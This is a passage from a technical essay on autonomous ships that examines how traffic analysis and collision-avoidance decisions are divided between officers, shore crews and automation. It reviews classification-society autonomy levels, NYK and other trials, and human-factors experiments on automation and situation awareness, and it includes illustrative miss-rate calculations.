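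No international scale settles how analysis moves from human to machine, and the adopted MASS Code doesn't keep the IMO's four degrees of autonomy. Bureau Veritas said in January 2024 that the industry had not yet agreed on a framework, and the classification societies' current documents still differ.

### One ship at several levels

All of these schemes allow functions on the same ship to have different levels. Bureau Veritas assigns a degree to each automation system and accepts that the degree may change during a voyage. According to the marine surveyors' institute IIMS in *Autonomous shipping whitepaper explores degrees of automation*, the Bureau Veritas white paper also recognises that a ship may have one or several autonomous functions, some of them controlled from shore.

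Software already routinely does some of the analysis on ships that nobody calls autonomous. Van den Broek mentions software on large container ships that works out which layers of containers the crew has to secure with rods. On the same ships, nobody stands at the helm in open sea, because the system follows a stored route.

The analysis can also be spread over several places. In van den Broek's account, the plan for the Norwegian container ship *Yara Birkeland* involved three shore centres, one to follow the logistics from the factory that owns the cargo, one to give technical help, and one to look after navigation. An engine fault during a difficult crossing would concern at least two of them, because the people judging the traffic would need to know how much power the ship still had.

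Setting an autonomy level for each function separately also doesn't ensure that one person can handle them all at once. EMSA cites principles for dividing work by Pritchett, Kim and Feigh, including that a person or system must be capable of each function assigned to it and of the whole set together. For example, one officer might supervise navigation, the engine room and the refrigerated cargo, each as needed. The officer can manage any one of these functions. But if a radar warning, a cooling fault and an engine alarm come within the same minute, the officer can't properly analyse all three, even though every function is operating at its approved level.

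### Is autonomy a matter of degree?

Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023) object to the idea of levels altogether, arguing in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* that autonomy is either present or absent. They rely on two definitions they helped add to the international vocabulary standard for autonomous ships. An automatic process can function without human control under specified conditions. A process is autonomous if its designers have also verified that automation can control it under certain conditions without human assistance. The difference is whether people can trust the process and turn their attention elsewhere.

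Their example is an ordinary autopilot that holds a course, in three situations:

- With no obstacles ahead, and an operator who knows that there will be none for some time, the autopilot is autonomous.
- In an area with obstacles, it is only automatic, because the operator has to keep judging whether it is still safe to continue.
- In the same area, but connected to an anti-collision radar that warns the operator early enough, it is autonomous again until the warning sounds.

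The autopilot does the same thing in all three cases, but the analysis changes. In the first case the operator has done it in advance, in the second the operator has to keep doing it, and in the third the radar does it. On this view, a function isn't autonomous if somebody has to keep checking the system's analysis of the traffic, however advanced the software is. ABS, by contrast, lists autopilots as automation because they follow predefined routines, and reserves autonomy for functions that can deal with conditions outside those routines.

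Rødseth and Wennersberg would therefore move many of the published levels to a different list. They point out that on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale a person is effectively in control up to level 6, and the automation from level 7. The lower levels describe how a person controls the machine, so calling them levels of autonomy is misleading. By the same reasoning, Bureau Veritas' A1 and A2 would be ways of operating a non-autonomous ship.

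They also doubt that the top level exists. Owners have to give a ship its task and sometimes change it on the way. The law will probably go on requiring a captain somewhere with some control, owners are unlikely to leave such an expensive asset unsupervised, and parts will fail. If a company already pays for an operator ashore, it is also usually cheaper to leave the most complicated situations to that person than to build software for all of them. Bureau Veritas' level A4 partly supports this view, since people can always take control of a ship with "full automation".

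The binary view is useful because it requires designers to state the conditions under which nobody has to watch. It still leaves a question of degree, because no anti-collision radar detects everything and somebody has to decide how reliable it must be before an operator may look away. The binary view also puts an officer who plots echoes by hand in the same category as one who reads a fully labelled display, since both have to pay attention, even though they do very different amounts of the analysis. Rødseth and Wennersberg partly make up for this with separate modes of cooperation, which depend on how much warning the operator gets.

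An older criticism comes from a task force that reported to the US Department of Defense in 2012. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (2020), a review of work on underwater and aerial drones, quotes its findings at length. The task force reviewed many department-funded studies of autonomy levels and found them "not particularly helpful" for design. It objected that such scales imply a vehicle can stay at one level for a whole mission, and that they draw attention to the machine and away from the people working with it. It recommended replacing levels with a framework that makes design trade-offs visible.

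The first objection no longer applies well to ships, because the classification societies assign levels to functions and Bureau Veritas lets those levels change during a voyage. The second still applies, because from A1 upwards Bureau Veritas describes the machine's abilities stage by stage but describes people mainly by whether they decide, confirm or supervise.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning respond to David Kaber, another researcher in the field, by questioning the evidence behind the levels. They doubt that the existing data on human performance can support design decisions in complex workplaces, or that the model predicts much. EMSA summarises their related criticism that levels ignore how complicated the working environment is. A system rated A1 might suit an officer on an empty ocean and overwhelm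 the same officer in the Singapore Strait, even though its rating would be the same in both places.

### Defining autonomy by responsibility

Myhre, Hellandsvik and Petersen (2019), in *A responsibility-centered approach to defining levels of automation*, review models from the previous forty years and suggest defining autonomy by responsibility instead of by what the machine does. They apply this definition to several cases and identify problems in the current definitions for autonomous ships.

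Two imaginary ships have the same software for detecting and classifying traffic. On the first, the officer must keep a full lookout and is accountable for anything the software misses. On the second, the company has formally accepted the software's lookout in place of the officer's, and the officer may do paperwork until the software raises an alert. A scale that lists only what the software can do would give both ships the same level, although the two arrangements are very different for the officer and for anyone investigating a collision.

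Defining autonomy by responsibility also has drawbacks. It does little to help an engineer decide what the cameras must detect or what the display should show. Depending on how the law develops, the same ship with the same software might count as autonomous in one country's waters but not in another's. The definition is also hard to apply if the rules for assigning responsibility are unclear.

The word "responsible" has more than one meaning in this field. In EMSA's framework, the agent that performs a function is responsible for its outcome, and that agent can be an automated navigation system. This use of the word identifies who does the job. It can't mean that the navigation system explains itself to a court or pays for the damage. Different agents can hold capability, authority and responsibility. For example, software may be able to interpret the traffic and have permission to turn the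 ship, while the master still has to answer for the result.

*On the Foundation of Autonomous Mobility* (2023), by the same three researchers, notes that the road, rail and water communities define autonomy or automation differently. Still, the commission that regulates shipping on the Rhine based its six levels for inland vessels on the six levels for cars, according to Rødseth and Wennersberg. Those levels focus on which parts of the control the automation takes over and what happens when it can no longer handle the situation. Both the Rhine commission and the car engineers have dropped the term "autonomy" and use "automation" instead.

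### What levels are good for

EMSA also cites Mica Endsley, who defends levels of autonomy. She argues that they help to communicate the range of choices to the people involved in a project, to study how automation affects performance and situation awareness, and to guide design. They help communication because a shipowner who asks a yard for an A2 system has already specified that the machine should propose and a person should confirm. Without a scale, the two sides would need a long discussion to check that they meant the same thing.

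How well a scale works also depends on what it is used for. Rødseth and Wennersberg distinguish scales for comparing autonomous systems, scales for relating automation to existing rules, as the IMO's degrees did, and scales for setting requirements, such as those of DNV and Lloyd's Register.

ABS offers an example of the last kind. It assigns each function a low, medium or high risk category based on the function's supervision level and the consequences of a failure. For a low-risk function, the builder submits the documents that ABS requires for Category II computer systems. For medium-risk and high-risk functions, the builder submits the documents for Category III. The supervision level can help sort functions by how much scrutiny they need without being a good theory of how an officer thinks.

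EMSA reports that both defenders and sceptics of autonomy levels think the levels need to be turned into models with more practical value. Its own framework replaces levels with a table of control actions. The table is more precise, but it needs a row for each of a ship's many actions, which makes it too long to fit on a certificate and for most people to read in a meeting.

The most sensible arrangement is probably to use a level as a short title, backed by an allocation table that has a separate entry for analysis and allows that entry to be "both". DNV's 2018 guideline comes closest to this. Even there, "both" can mean that an officer works out the traffic independently and compares the result with the software's, or that the officer only corrects a label now and then.

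## What sharing the analysis can mean in practice

An entry such as "both" in the analysis column of an allocation table can stand for at least four ways of working:

- Independent analysis: the officer and the system each work out the traffic situation separately, then compare results.
- Checking: the system analyses the traffic and the officer checks its conclusions.
- Dividing the work: each does a different part. For example, the system calculates the CPA and the officer works out what the other crew intends to do.
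- Taking turns: either the system or a person does the analysis, depending on conditions such as traffic and visibility.

This is an informal grouping for comparing designs, and no standard or classification society uses it. Real systems often combine two or more of these arrangements.

### Performing, supporting and supervising

EMSA's 2020 framework describes three roles in joint work. The performing agent either does all of a control action or combines contributions from others, and is responsible for the outcome. A supporting agent does a smaller part of the action or helps in some other way. A supervising agent makes sure the system is running or the function is going as intended.

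In the arrival-time example, the remote operator might load an old version of the port's traffic regulations. The navigation system would still be responsible for the wrong arrival time, because its task was to combine the contributions. The rule gives the system's designers a reason to build in a check on the data that operators load.

Supervising a function is much more work than supervising a system. A person who supervises the system watches a summary and responds to alarms. To supervise a function, the person has to follow its steps closely and be able to understand and validate how the system handles information at each stage.

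A follow-up report, EMSA's *Specific MASS Concepts & Risk Evaluation Technique Proposed for Testing the RBAT* (2021), changed the rule about responsibility. Only one agent can perform a control action in normal operation. The supervisor must be a different agent, can overrule the performing agent, and is responsible for the outcome. If software identifies dangerous ships under an officer's supervision and misses one, the software is responsible under the 2020 rule and the officer is responsible under the 2021 rule. Neither rule settles who is legally liable.

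The 2021 report also distinguishes active supervision, which is continuous, from passive supervision, in which a person is on standby for alarms. Passive supervision suits cases where the person has enough time to understand the situation before intervening. Machines can also supervise, provided they can intervene without a person. An ordinary CPA alarm doesn't qualify because it can only warn.

Because each action has only one performing agent, "both" is no longer a valid entry. The person filling in the table has to split the action until each part has a single performer. If that becomes too detailed, EMSA allows them to name the agent that makes the decision and list the others in a separate column. This shortcut can hide who does the analysis. On a ship where software analyses the traffic and the officer decides, the officer would be listed as the performer of the undivided action "avoid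 the crossing ship", and the software would appear only among the "other systems and roles involved".

The table below applies the 2020 method to collision avoidance under each of the four arrangements, with the analysis in its own rows.

| Arrangement | Control action | Performing agent | Other agent | Role of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent analysis | Identify dangerous ships from radar and AIS | System | None | – |
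| | Identify dangerous ships by eye and compass | Officer | None | – |
| | Compare the two results | Officer | System | Support: displays its result |
| Checking | Identify dangerous ships | System | Officer | Supervise: verifies the result |
| Dividing the work | Calculate the CPA | System | None | – |
| | Predict what the other crew will do | Officer | System | Support: displays the ship's past track |
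| | Combine the CPA with the prediction | Officer | System | Support: displays the CPA |
| Taking turns | Identify dangerous ships within the operational envelope | System | Operator | Supervise: responds to alarms |
| | Identify dangerous ships outside it | Operator | System | Support: displays sensor data |

Designers can easily forget the rows for comparing and combining, because nobody has to do either on a ship where one party does all the analysis.

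### Independent analysis

Suppose a system uses radar and AIS to list the ships it classes as dangerous. The officer makes their own list by looking out of the window and taking compass bearings, without having seen the system's. Every few minutes, the officer compares the two.

If the lists differ, at least one of them is wrong, but the difference doesn't show which. Engineers sometimes settle such disagreements by majority vote, but that takes at least three components. Under the collision regulations, doubt counts as risk, so the officer should treat a ship as dangerous if it is on either list, at least until a closer look settles the matter. This means more false alarms, since the bridge now has the officer's as well as the system's. Zhang and colleagues also cite research showing that such differences between a person's awareness and a system's increase stress and impair decisions.

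Independent analysis doesn't save any labour, because the officer keeps a full conventional watch and also has to compare the two analyses. An officer who has already seen the system's list will find it hard to look at the traffic afresh, so a designer could hide that list until the officer has entered their own. However, EMSA warns that people may find workarounds or stop using automation that forces them to work in a fixed sequence. For example, a busy officer might enter anything just to see the system's list.

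The Japanese shipping company NYK made this kind of comparison after a trial in 2019. According to NYK (2019), the software, the Sherpa System for Real ship (SSR), calculates the best route from the environmental conditions. The company planned to adjust it based on differences between the software's course and the one that professionals judged best, according to Marine Technology News' *Inside NYK's World-First Autonomous Ship Trial*. Comparing courses afterwards can improve the software, but it comes too late to warn the officer. Adjusting the software to match professional judgement might also reproduce some of the professionals' mistakes, which would make it less useful as a second opinion.

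The officer's habits can also affect whether two analyses are independent. The Maritime Executive's *NYK Tests AI System to Automatically Identify Navigation Hazards* (2021) describes a trial that used cameras and image recognition to look for hazards that the human eye might miss. With such a system, the officer's analysis stays independent of the software's if they keep looking out as before, but not if they leave the lookout to the software and check only what it marks.

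### The system analyses and a person checks

NYK chose checking for its Action Planning System. In an early announcement, NYK (2018) described a system that would collect, integrate and analyse information around the ship and prepare a plan. It would carry out the plan once an operator on board or ashore had approved it. Kutsuna, Ando and colleagues (2019), in *NYK's Approach for Autonomous Navigation*, set out the design and divided the work as follows:

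| Task | Main role | Secondary role |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Machine | Human |
| Information integration | Machine | Human |
| Risk analysis and action planning | Machine | None |
| Verification and approval | Human | None |
| Execution and control | Machine | Human |

In the table, the human has no role in the risk analysis. But verification includes judging whether the plan is appropriate and modifying it if necessary, and an officer can't do that without some view of the traffic. The officer therefore has to either do more analysis than the table shows or approve plans without knowing whether they are safe.

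This somewhat weakens the business case. NYK wants the system to reduce the crew's workload and allow one person to run the bridge. Kutsuna and colleagues expect a large reduction because the system leads every task except verification and approval. An officer who verifies each plan thoroughly would save time on plotting and calculating, but not on looking out and thinking about the traffic.

The system's operational envelope, the set of conditions for using it, also requires human judgement to validate the results. If a tired officer approves five plans in a row without checking them, the ship is operating outside the envelope, and the display may not show any change.

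The designers were aware of such problems. Their risk assessment lists more than 40 hazards, including the crew failing to verify a plan, the crew relying too much on the system, and the system failing to detect small boats and buoys. These can easily occur together, because an officer who relies too much on the display has little reason to search for a boat that isn't on it. Before testing the system at sea, NYK estimated how often each hazard would occur and how severe it would be. From these estimates, it concluded that the system, with its safety measures, would be much safer than current navigation systems.

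How the crew and the system share the analysis can change while the system is running. In the state "Normal 1", the system has reliable information and the crew only verifies and approves. In "Normal 2", some information is missing and a person has to supply it, so the crew and the system divide the work. In "Failed", the system can't produce a proper analysis even with human help, and the crew takes over. The design also includes a future "Normal 0", in which the system could usually skip human approval.

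These states depend mainly on whether the system is getting the data it needs. If the radar is working normally but the analysis leaves out a wooden boat because it reflects radar poorly, the state could well remain "Normal 1". An officer who spots the boat can reject the plan, but also needs a way to add the boat to the system's picture. Otherwise the next plan may not account for it either.

A worked example in the Japan Ship Technology Research Association's *Risk analysis procedure for MASS* gives a better idea of the officer's job. It describes a 45-metre ferry whose system detects other ships and drifting objects, prepares a plan and holds it until the crew approves. During normal navigation, the crew has to:

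- check the information on the ferry, other ships, drifting objects and the weather
- check the plan, then approve or revise it
- constantly monitor how each system is operating
- constantly monitor the ferry's surroundings
- change to manual control when necessary.

A crew that did all of this would come close to analyzing the traffic independently. Experiments are needed to find out whether people can keep it up for a whole watch, because a list of duties doesn't show that they can.

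One of the ferry's operating conditions is that there are no dangerous obstacles smaller than one metre within 500 metres. The software determines whether the ferry is inside its operational envelope, but it can't detect obstacles that small, so only the crew's lookout can establish that this condition holds. At 12 knots, a ship covers 500 metres in about 80 seconds, so a glance every few minutes wouldn't be enough.

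Approval also takes time. If the officer is busy or unsure, the ferry presumably continues on the last plan the crew approved while the other ship gets closer. A system that waits for approval therefore needs to show how much time is left to decide.

The Japanese shipping company Kawasaki Kisen Kaisha and its partners developed another design, a manoeuvring assistant that suggests up to two routes for avoiding a collision, according to The Motorship's *ClassNK AiP for autonomous navigation software*. Either route brings the ship back to its original course within an hour. The choice gives the officer more say in the decision, but both routes come from the same analysis. If the system has missed a fishing boat, both might pass too close to it.

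In 2020, NYK received ClassNK's approval in principle, which covers a concept design and not a finished ship, for a framework called APExS. Its computers support the crew's situational awareness and carry out manoeuvres that the crew has approved, according to NYK's *Autonomous Ship Framework obtains AiP from ClassNK* (2020). Its successor, APExS-auto, automates the approval as well as the analysis and planning, according to gCaptain's *ClassNK issues AiP for Fully Autonomous Ship Framework* (2022). ABS (2025) has also given APExS-auto approval in principle. Unless somebody was separately assigned to supervise from ashore, nobody would be checking the analysis.

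### Dividing the work

In the crossing encounter described earlier, the system calculates the CPA from its measurements. The officer expects the other ship, a local ferry, to turn at the next buoy and calls its crew by radio to check. The system's data include neither the officer's local knowledge nor the ferry crew's reply.

The two can't really contradict each other, because they address different questions. A more likely problem is that nobody combines them. If the same software then plans the manoeuvre, the officer has to enter the ferry's expected turn. If the system had no way to accept that information, it would plan as if the ferry were going to keep straight on.

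From minute to minute, the officer watches for changes in the other ship's behaviour, uses the radio and updates the prediction. This is less work than a complete analysis, and many people do it well. But neither part of the analysis is done twice, so an officer who trusts the calculated distance won't notice an error in it, and the software can't detect that the officer has mistaken one ferry for another.

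People ashore and systems on board can also divide the analysis. NYK (2026) describes demonstrations with four ships, including a passenger ferry that serves a remote island, as part of MEGURI2040, the Nippon Foundation's project on fully autonomous ships. Shore centres monitor several ships at once, support their navigation and engine functions, and plan voyages. *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation* describes a ship changing course after a centre sent it an updated route. According to the equipment maker Furuno (2025), the automated tasks are detecting objects, generating routes that avoid dangerous areas, and following those routes.

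These demonstrations mostly share the analysis by combining divided work with supervision. The centre can consider the whole voyage, while the ship's sensors show what is nearby. A new route can therefore look fine from shore but lead towards a group of small boats that only the ship's cameras have picked up. A person or system has to compare the new route with the local traffic before the ship follows it.

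### Taking turns

The SEAMLESS project, which includes the Norwegian manufacturer Kongsberg Maritime, has worked on shore crews who look after several ships. Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* (July 2026), describes how the crews' screens work. In normal operation, they show only the most critical information about each ship. If a ship runs into difficulty, the system alerts the crew and the screens change to a full overview. If several ships have problems at once, responsibility passes to another remote crew.

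Here the ship's systems and the people ashore take turns doing the analysis, with what EMSA would call passive supervision in between. Until there is an alert, the ship's systems hold the detailed data and do the analysis, and the people ashore can't disagree with it because they haven't seen enough to form a view. After an alert, they have to form their own understanding of the situation, as does a second crew that takes over an additional ship.

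Some of these ships still carry people. Krogness gives the example of the *Marit*, an electric cargo ship that crosses the Oslofjord with two people on board while it awaits final approval to sail without them. They can take control if necessary, so for now the ship has a fallback that doesn't depend on the connection to shore.

In the Japanese ferry example, the system and the crew also take turns, with set limits for when they switch. The system may be in charge with up to eight ships within three nautical miles, wind of up to 7 metres per second, waves of up to 1.5 metres and visibility of at least 500 metres. When conditions fall outside any of these limits, an alarm sounds and the crew switches to manual control. The crew therefore takes over the analysis when it is hardest. Because the crew has been monitoring the surroundings all along, it should be better prepared than people ashore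 who have seen only a summary.

### How many dangers a second analysis catches

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 dangerous ships and objects approach a fleet. The system misses 2% of them, and an officer working alone misses 5%. If either one detects a danger, the ship avoids it.

| Who is looking | Dangers missed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 500 | 5% |
| System alone | 200 | 2% |
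| Both, with independent misses | 10 | 0.1% |
| Both, if the officer misses half of what the system misses | 100 | 1% |
| Both, if the officer misses everything the system misses | 200 | 2% |

If the misses are independent, the officer overlooks 5% of the 200 dangers that the system has missed, which leaves 10. If the officer overlooks half of them, 100 remain. This is ten times worse, though still better than the officer or the system alone. The general formula is:

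P(both miss) = P(system misses) × P(officer misses, given that the system has missed)

The benefit of the second analysis depends on the last term, which separate tests of the officer and the system don't measure. An officer who misses 100 of the system's 200 misses, and 400 of the other 9,800 dangers, still has an overall miss rate of 5%. Tested alone, this officer gets the same result as one who misses 5% of dangers independently of the system. To tell the two apart, a tester has to look at how the officer handles the dangers that the system misses. These are rare, so the test needs many encounters or a simulator in which the tester can plant them.

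The officer and the system may both miss a target that is hard for anyone to detect, such as a low grey boat in rain. They may also depend on the same equipment, in which case one fault can mislead both. An officer who checks a radar-based analysis on the same radar therefore has only a weak check, and looking out of the window is much more independent. The 2021 EMSA method includes a useful precaution against shared dependence, a table listing the other systems that each control action needs.

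The officer may also look less carefully because the system is there. An officer who used to miss 5% of dangers might miss far more, including most of those the system misses. In the extreme case, the ship is no safer than with the system alone, even though a qualified person is on the bridge.

The table also assumes that the officer acts on every correct warning. When the officer's and the system's misses are independent, the system detects 490 dangers that the officer misses. If the officer dismisses one in ten of these warnings as false alarms, the ship fails to avoid 59 dangers instead of 10. The rule for handling disagreements can therefore matter more than a small improvement in the sensors.

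The calculation is different when people and systems divide the work. Suppose the system gets its part wrong in 2% of encounters and the officer gets the other part wrong in 5%, independently of each other. If the analysis is right only when both parts are right, it is wrong in 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9% of encounters. Dividing the work doesn't provide a second chance to catch an error, but it can still be a good idea if each party is much better at its own part than the other would be.

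Taking turns doesn't provide one either, unless someone keeps watching between turns. If the system handles 90% of the dangers with a 2% miss rate and people handle the rest with a 5% miss rate, the overall miss rate is 2.3%. The real figure could be higher, because people would get the harder encounters and might have little time to prepare.

An independent check is particularly hard to arrange ashore. Kutsuna and colleagues note that a remote operator needs extra sensors and cameras to replace the view from the bridge, and protection against communication failures. If the detection software uses the same cameras, salt on a lens can hide a boat from both the software and the operator.

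## Whether automating analysis is safer than automating decisions

In scales that assign the stages separately, the machine takes over analysis before decisions. There is a safety argument for this order as well as a practical reason, and researchers have tested parts of the safety argument in other fields.

### The argument for handing over analysis first

The argument has three premises:

1. A person who still makes the decisions stays engaged with the situation.
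2. An engaged person can catch a faulty analysis before it turns into action.
3. Handing over the decision removes this catch.

If all three are true, analysis should go to the machine first, and decisions later or never.

Suppose the software labels a fishing boat as a buoy. An officer who has to choose the manoeuvre will check the depth on the chart, look at the other traffic and probably glance out of the window, and may notice that the supposed buoy is moving. If the software also chooses the manoeuvre, the officer's work no longer gives them a reason to look out of the window.

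The first premise is psychological and gets some support from the generation effect, a finding from memory research that people remember what they have produced themselves better than what they have only read. An officer who has just compared two manoeuvres should therefore have a better idea of where the other ships are than one who has only read the result.

The second premise depends on both what the officer can see and how attentive they are. The third is too strong, because a person who supervises an automated decision can still object to it. But the argument needs only a weaker premise, that supervisors catch fewer errors or catch them later.

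There is also an unstated premise that when people keep the decision, their own bad decisions don't outweigh the errors they catch.

### The meta-analysis of 18 experiments

The main test is a meta-analysis that Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published in 2014. They searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onwards, and asked colleagues for unpublished reports. They found 18 studies that compared at least two degrees of automation on at least one relevant measure. A system counted as having a higher degree of automation if it took over a later stage or did more of the work within a stage.

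Few of the studies reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each study, once from least to most automated and once by how well people performed. They gave two conditions different performance ranks only if the difference in performance was statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 (opposite order) to +1 (same order), for each study and averaged it across studies.

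| Measure | Studies | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Performance on a second task while it worked | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation went with better results in normal operation and worse results after a breakdown. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Five studies found a loss of awareness, four found no effect and two found an improvement. The workload result fell just short of statistical significance. Ranks also don't measure the size of an effect, so a tau of −1 could stand for a delay of one second or one minute.

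In the six studies that compared support for analysis with support for choosing an action, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68 and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The researchers concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once automation does some or all of the choosing for them. They recommended keeping people at least partly involved in selecting and carrying out actions where recovery matters.

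This is the best-known evidence for the usual order of handover, but the figure of −0.90 is based on little data. According to the meta-analysis's table, only two of the six studies measured performance after a breakdown, with results of −0.82 and −1. The same three people carried out both studies, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. The meta-analysts also found the boundary afterwards, while looking for factors that might explain why some studies showed a stronger effect than others. The boundary may well be real, but other groups need to test it.

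The breakdown measure doesn't match the second premise very well either. In these tests the automation stopped completely and people had to do its task by hand. On a bridge, that is like a screen going blank, which the officer would notice at once, whereas the display looks normal when software mislabels a boat. The meta-analysis did include cases in which people followed wrong advice without noticing, but it counted them as signs of poor awareness, and the overall correlation for awareness was fairly weak.

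### Experiments with a robotic arm, aircraft and a submarine

Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) asked 36 participants to act as a payload specialist in space and move a simulated robotic arm to its targets. One automated aid recommended camera views, and another helped control the arm's path. The researchers varied the stage of automation, and in some scenarios either the path control or a separate hazard-avoidance system failed. Later stages steadily improved performance and lowered workload when the automation was reliable, but led to severe losses in performance when it failed.

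Li and colleagues concluded that a medium stage seems preferable. The 2014 meta-analysis is more cautious, because it found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without risk. The two sources also aren't fully independent, since the meta-analysis included an unpublished report on robotic-arm automation by the same four researchers, probably about the same experiment. That report had the most extreme results of the 18 studies, with a tau of +1 for routine performance and −1 for both workload and awareness.

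A military example comes closer to automating the analysis alone. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified the target while the pilot controlled the weapon's release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task with this split than under full automation. This suggests they stayed more alert, which supports the first premise, but it doesn't show that they would have noticed if the computer had identified the wrong target.

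Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) ran a newer and larger test of the boundary in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. They had 204 students watch simulated air traffic for pairs of aircraft that would come too close to each other. Half of the students used an aid that highlighted every pair at the same altitude on converging paths, including pairs that would pass safely, and then worked out which pairs were really in conflict. For the other half, the automation resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft to a different altitude. In both groups, the automation handled 24 of the 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six.

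Students whose automation acted by itself took 12.1 seconds longer than the other group to resolve the conflicts the automation had missed, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how many they resolved. This supports only the weaker version of the third premise, because the students who had handed over the decision caught the errors later but about as often.

This experiment also may not separate analysis from decisions. To resolve a conflict, a student only had to click on the two aircraft, and the simulator moved one of them up by 1,000 feet, so there was no manoeuvre to choose. Students with the highlighting aid mostly still had to predict whether two aircraft would come too close, which is analysis. Their faster recovery therefore supports leaving people part of the analysis at least as much as it supports leaving them the decision.

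Keeping people busy can also make them miss the automation's errors. Griffiths and colleagues asked the students to rate their workload every three minutes on a ten-point scale. For each point above their own average, students were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict that the automation had missed. An officer in a crowded strait may be fully engaged and still miss an automation error because there is too much else to do.

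The experiment closest to a ship's bridge involved a simulated submarine. *Training SONAR spatial interpretation using virtual reality* describes how Chen and colleagues had participants follow several vessels on a sonar display that plots bearings over time. Some participants had automated lines on the display to help them recognise how a vessel was behaving. The lines improved their classification of vessels and, in some versions of the experiment, their judgements of the closest point of approach. But there were signs that the lines lowered their scores on a standard test of situation awareness.

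This counts against the first premise, because the lines supported only the analysis. If people can lose track of the situation while still making every judgement themselves, leaving them the decision isn't enough to keep them engaged.

### The dispute over laboratory results

Jamieson and Skraaning, who doubt that levels of automation predict much in complex workplaces, also object to the mix of studies in the 2014 meta-analysis. Only four of its 18 studies had participants who weren't students. Two of the four used military personnel, in one case on tasks outside their expertise, one used air traffic controllers, and one used airline pilots. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none found a loss. Only the study with air traffic controllers measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect of the degree of automation.

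Four studies are too few to show that professionals are immune, and they give the meta-analysis almost no evidence about people like a ship's officer, who has years of experience and knows the equipment.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then ran their own experiment, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, with licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. One valve stuck open during the test. Later, a disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown made the same valve matter again, and the crew had to close a second valve to stop the loss of coolant.

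The crews' situation awareness scores rose with the degree of automation, and neither their workload nor their handling of the failure changed measurably. According to the lumberjack effect, more automation should have worsened both their awareness and their handling of the failure.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied with five criticisms in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The most important is that the failure was in a valve, while the procedure system that was supposed to help the crew never broke down or gave wrong advice. A maritime equivalent would be to test collision avoidance software by jamming the rudder. More automation might well help with a jammed rudder, but the test wouldn't show whether the officer could cope with a mistake by the software.

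Their second criticism is about how the experiment measured awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Similarly, an officer can know that the CPA matters without knowing that it has dropped to 0.3 miles.

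The other three points are that eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference, that the experiment didn't measure routine performance, and that the operators reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning had given these reports little weight because performance didn't change.

*The Harder They Fall* (2020) defends the earlier conclusions. It adds data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments, which greatly increases the statistical power, and still finds no effect on response time or performance. This largely answers the criticism about sample size. It doesn't answer the first criticism, because more data about stuck valves can't show what happens when the support system is wrong.

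The 2014 correlations are a poor basis for predicting how a trained officer would perform, and Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still an open question whether the lumberjack effect applies to complex workplaces. But the nuclear experiment doesn't refute the argument for handing over analysis first, because the crews never faced a faulty analysis. In later writing, Jamieson and Skraaning call for experiments with a wider range of failures, including sensors that feed bad data to software that works as designed. Such a failure is much closer to the danger on a ship, where radar may not pick up a wooden boat.

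### When the person sees only the processed picture

Another objection, which doesn't depend on these experiments, is that a wrong analysis also shapes the decision. In the earlier example of an AIS message attached to the wrong radar echo, an engaged officer could think hard about the display and still hold course if everything on it contained the same mistake.

The students in the air traffic experiment didn't have this problem because their map showed the altitude, speed and projected path of every aircraft, including those the automation had missed. An operator ashore who receives only a diagram with labelled ships has much less information.

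A wrong suggestion can hinder people even when they have the original information. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, participants sorted shapes with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. They processed the information less efficiently when the aid's cue was wrong than when it was right, and they were more likely to seek its help when the task was difficult. Sorting shapes is very different from keeping a watch, but if navigators behave similarly, they will rely on the software most in fog or dense traffic, when it may also be least reliable.

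An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the software's analysis is wrong in 200 of 10,000 encounters. Officers who can see the original radar and the sea catch 50% of these errors if they make the decisions and 20% if they only supervise. Officers who see only the processed picture catch 5% and 2% respectively. When the analysis is right, officers choose a bad manoeuvre in 0.5% of encounters and the software does so in 0.2%.

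| Who decides, and what the officer sees | Faulty analyses not caught | Bad manoeuvres after a correct analysis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer decides, with original information | 100 | 49 | 149 |
| Software decides, with original information | 160 | 20 | 180 |
| Officer decides, with processed picture only | 190 | 49 | 239 |
| Software decides, with processed picture only | 196 | 20 | 216 |

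With the original information, it is safer to leave the decision to the officer. With only the processed picture, it is safer to hand it over, because the officer adds bad manoeuvres and catches hardly any errors in return. This is where the unstated premise matters. Keeping the decision with a person makes sense only if

m × (c₁ − c₂) > (1 − m) × (d₁ − d₂)

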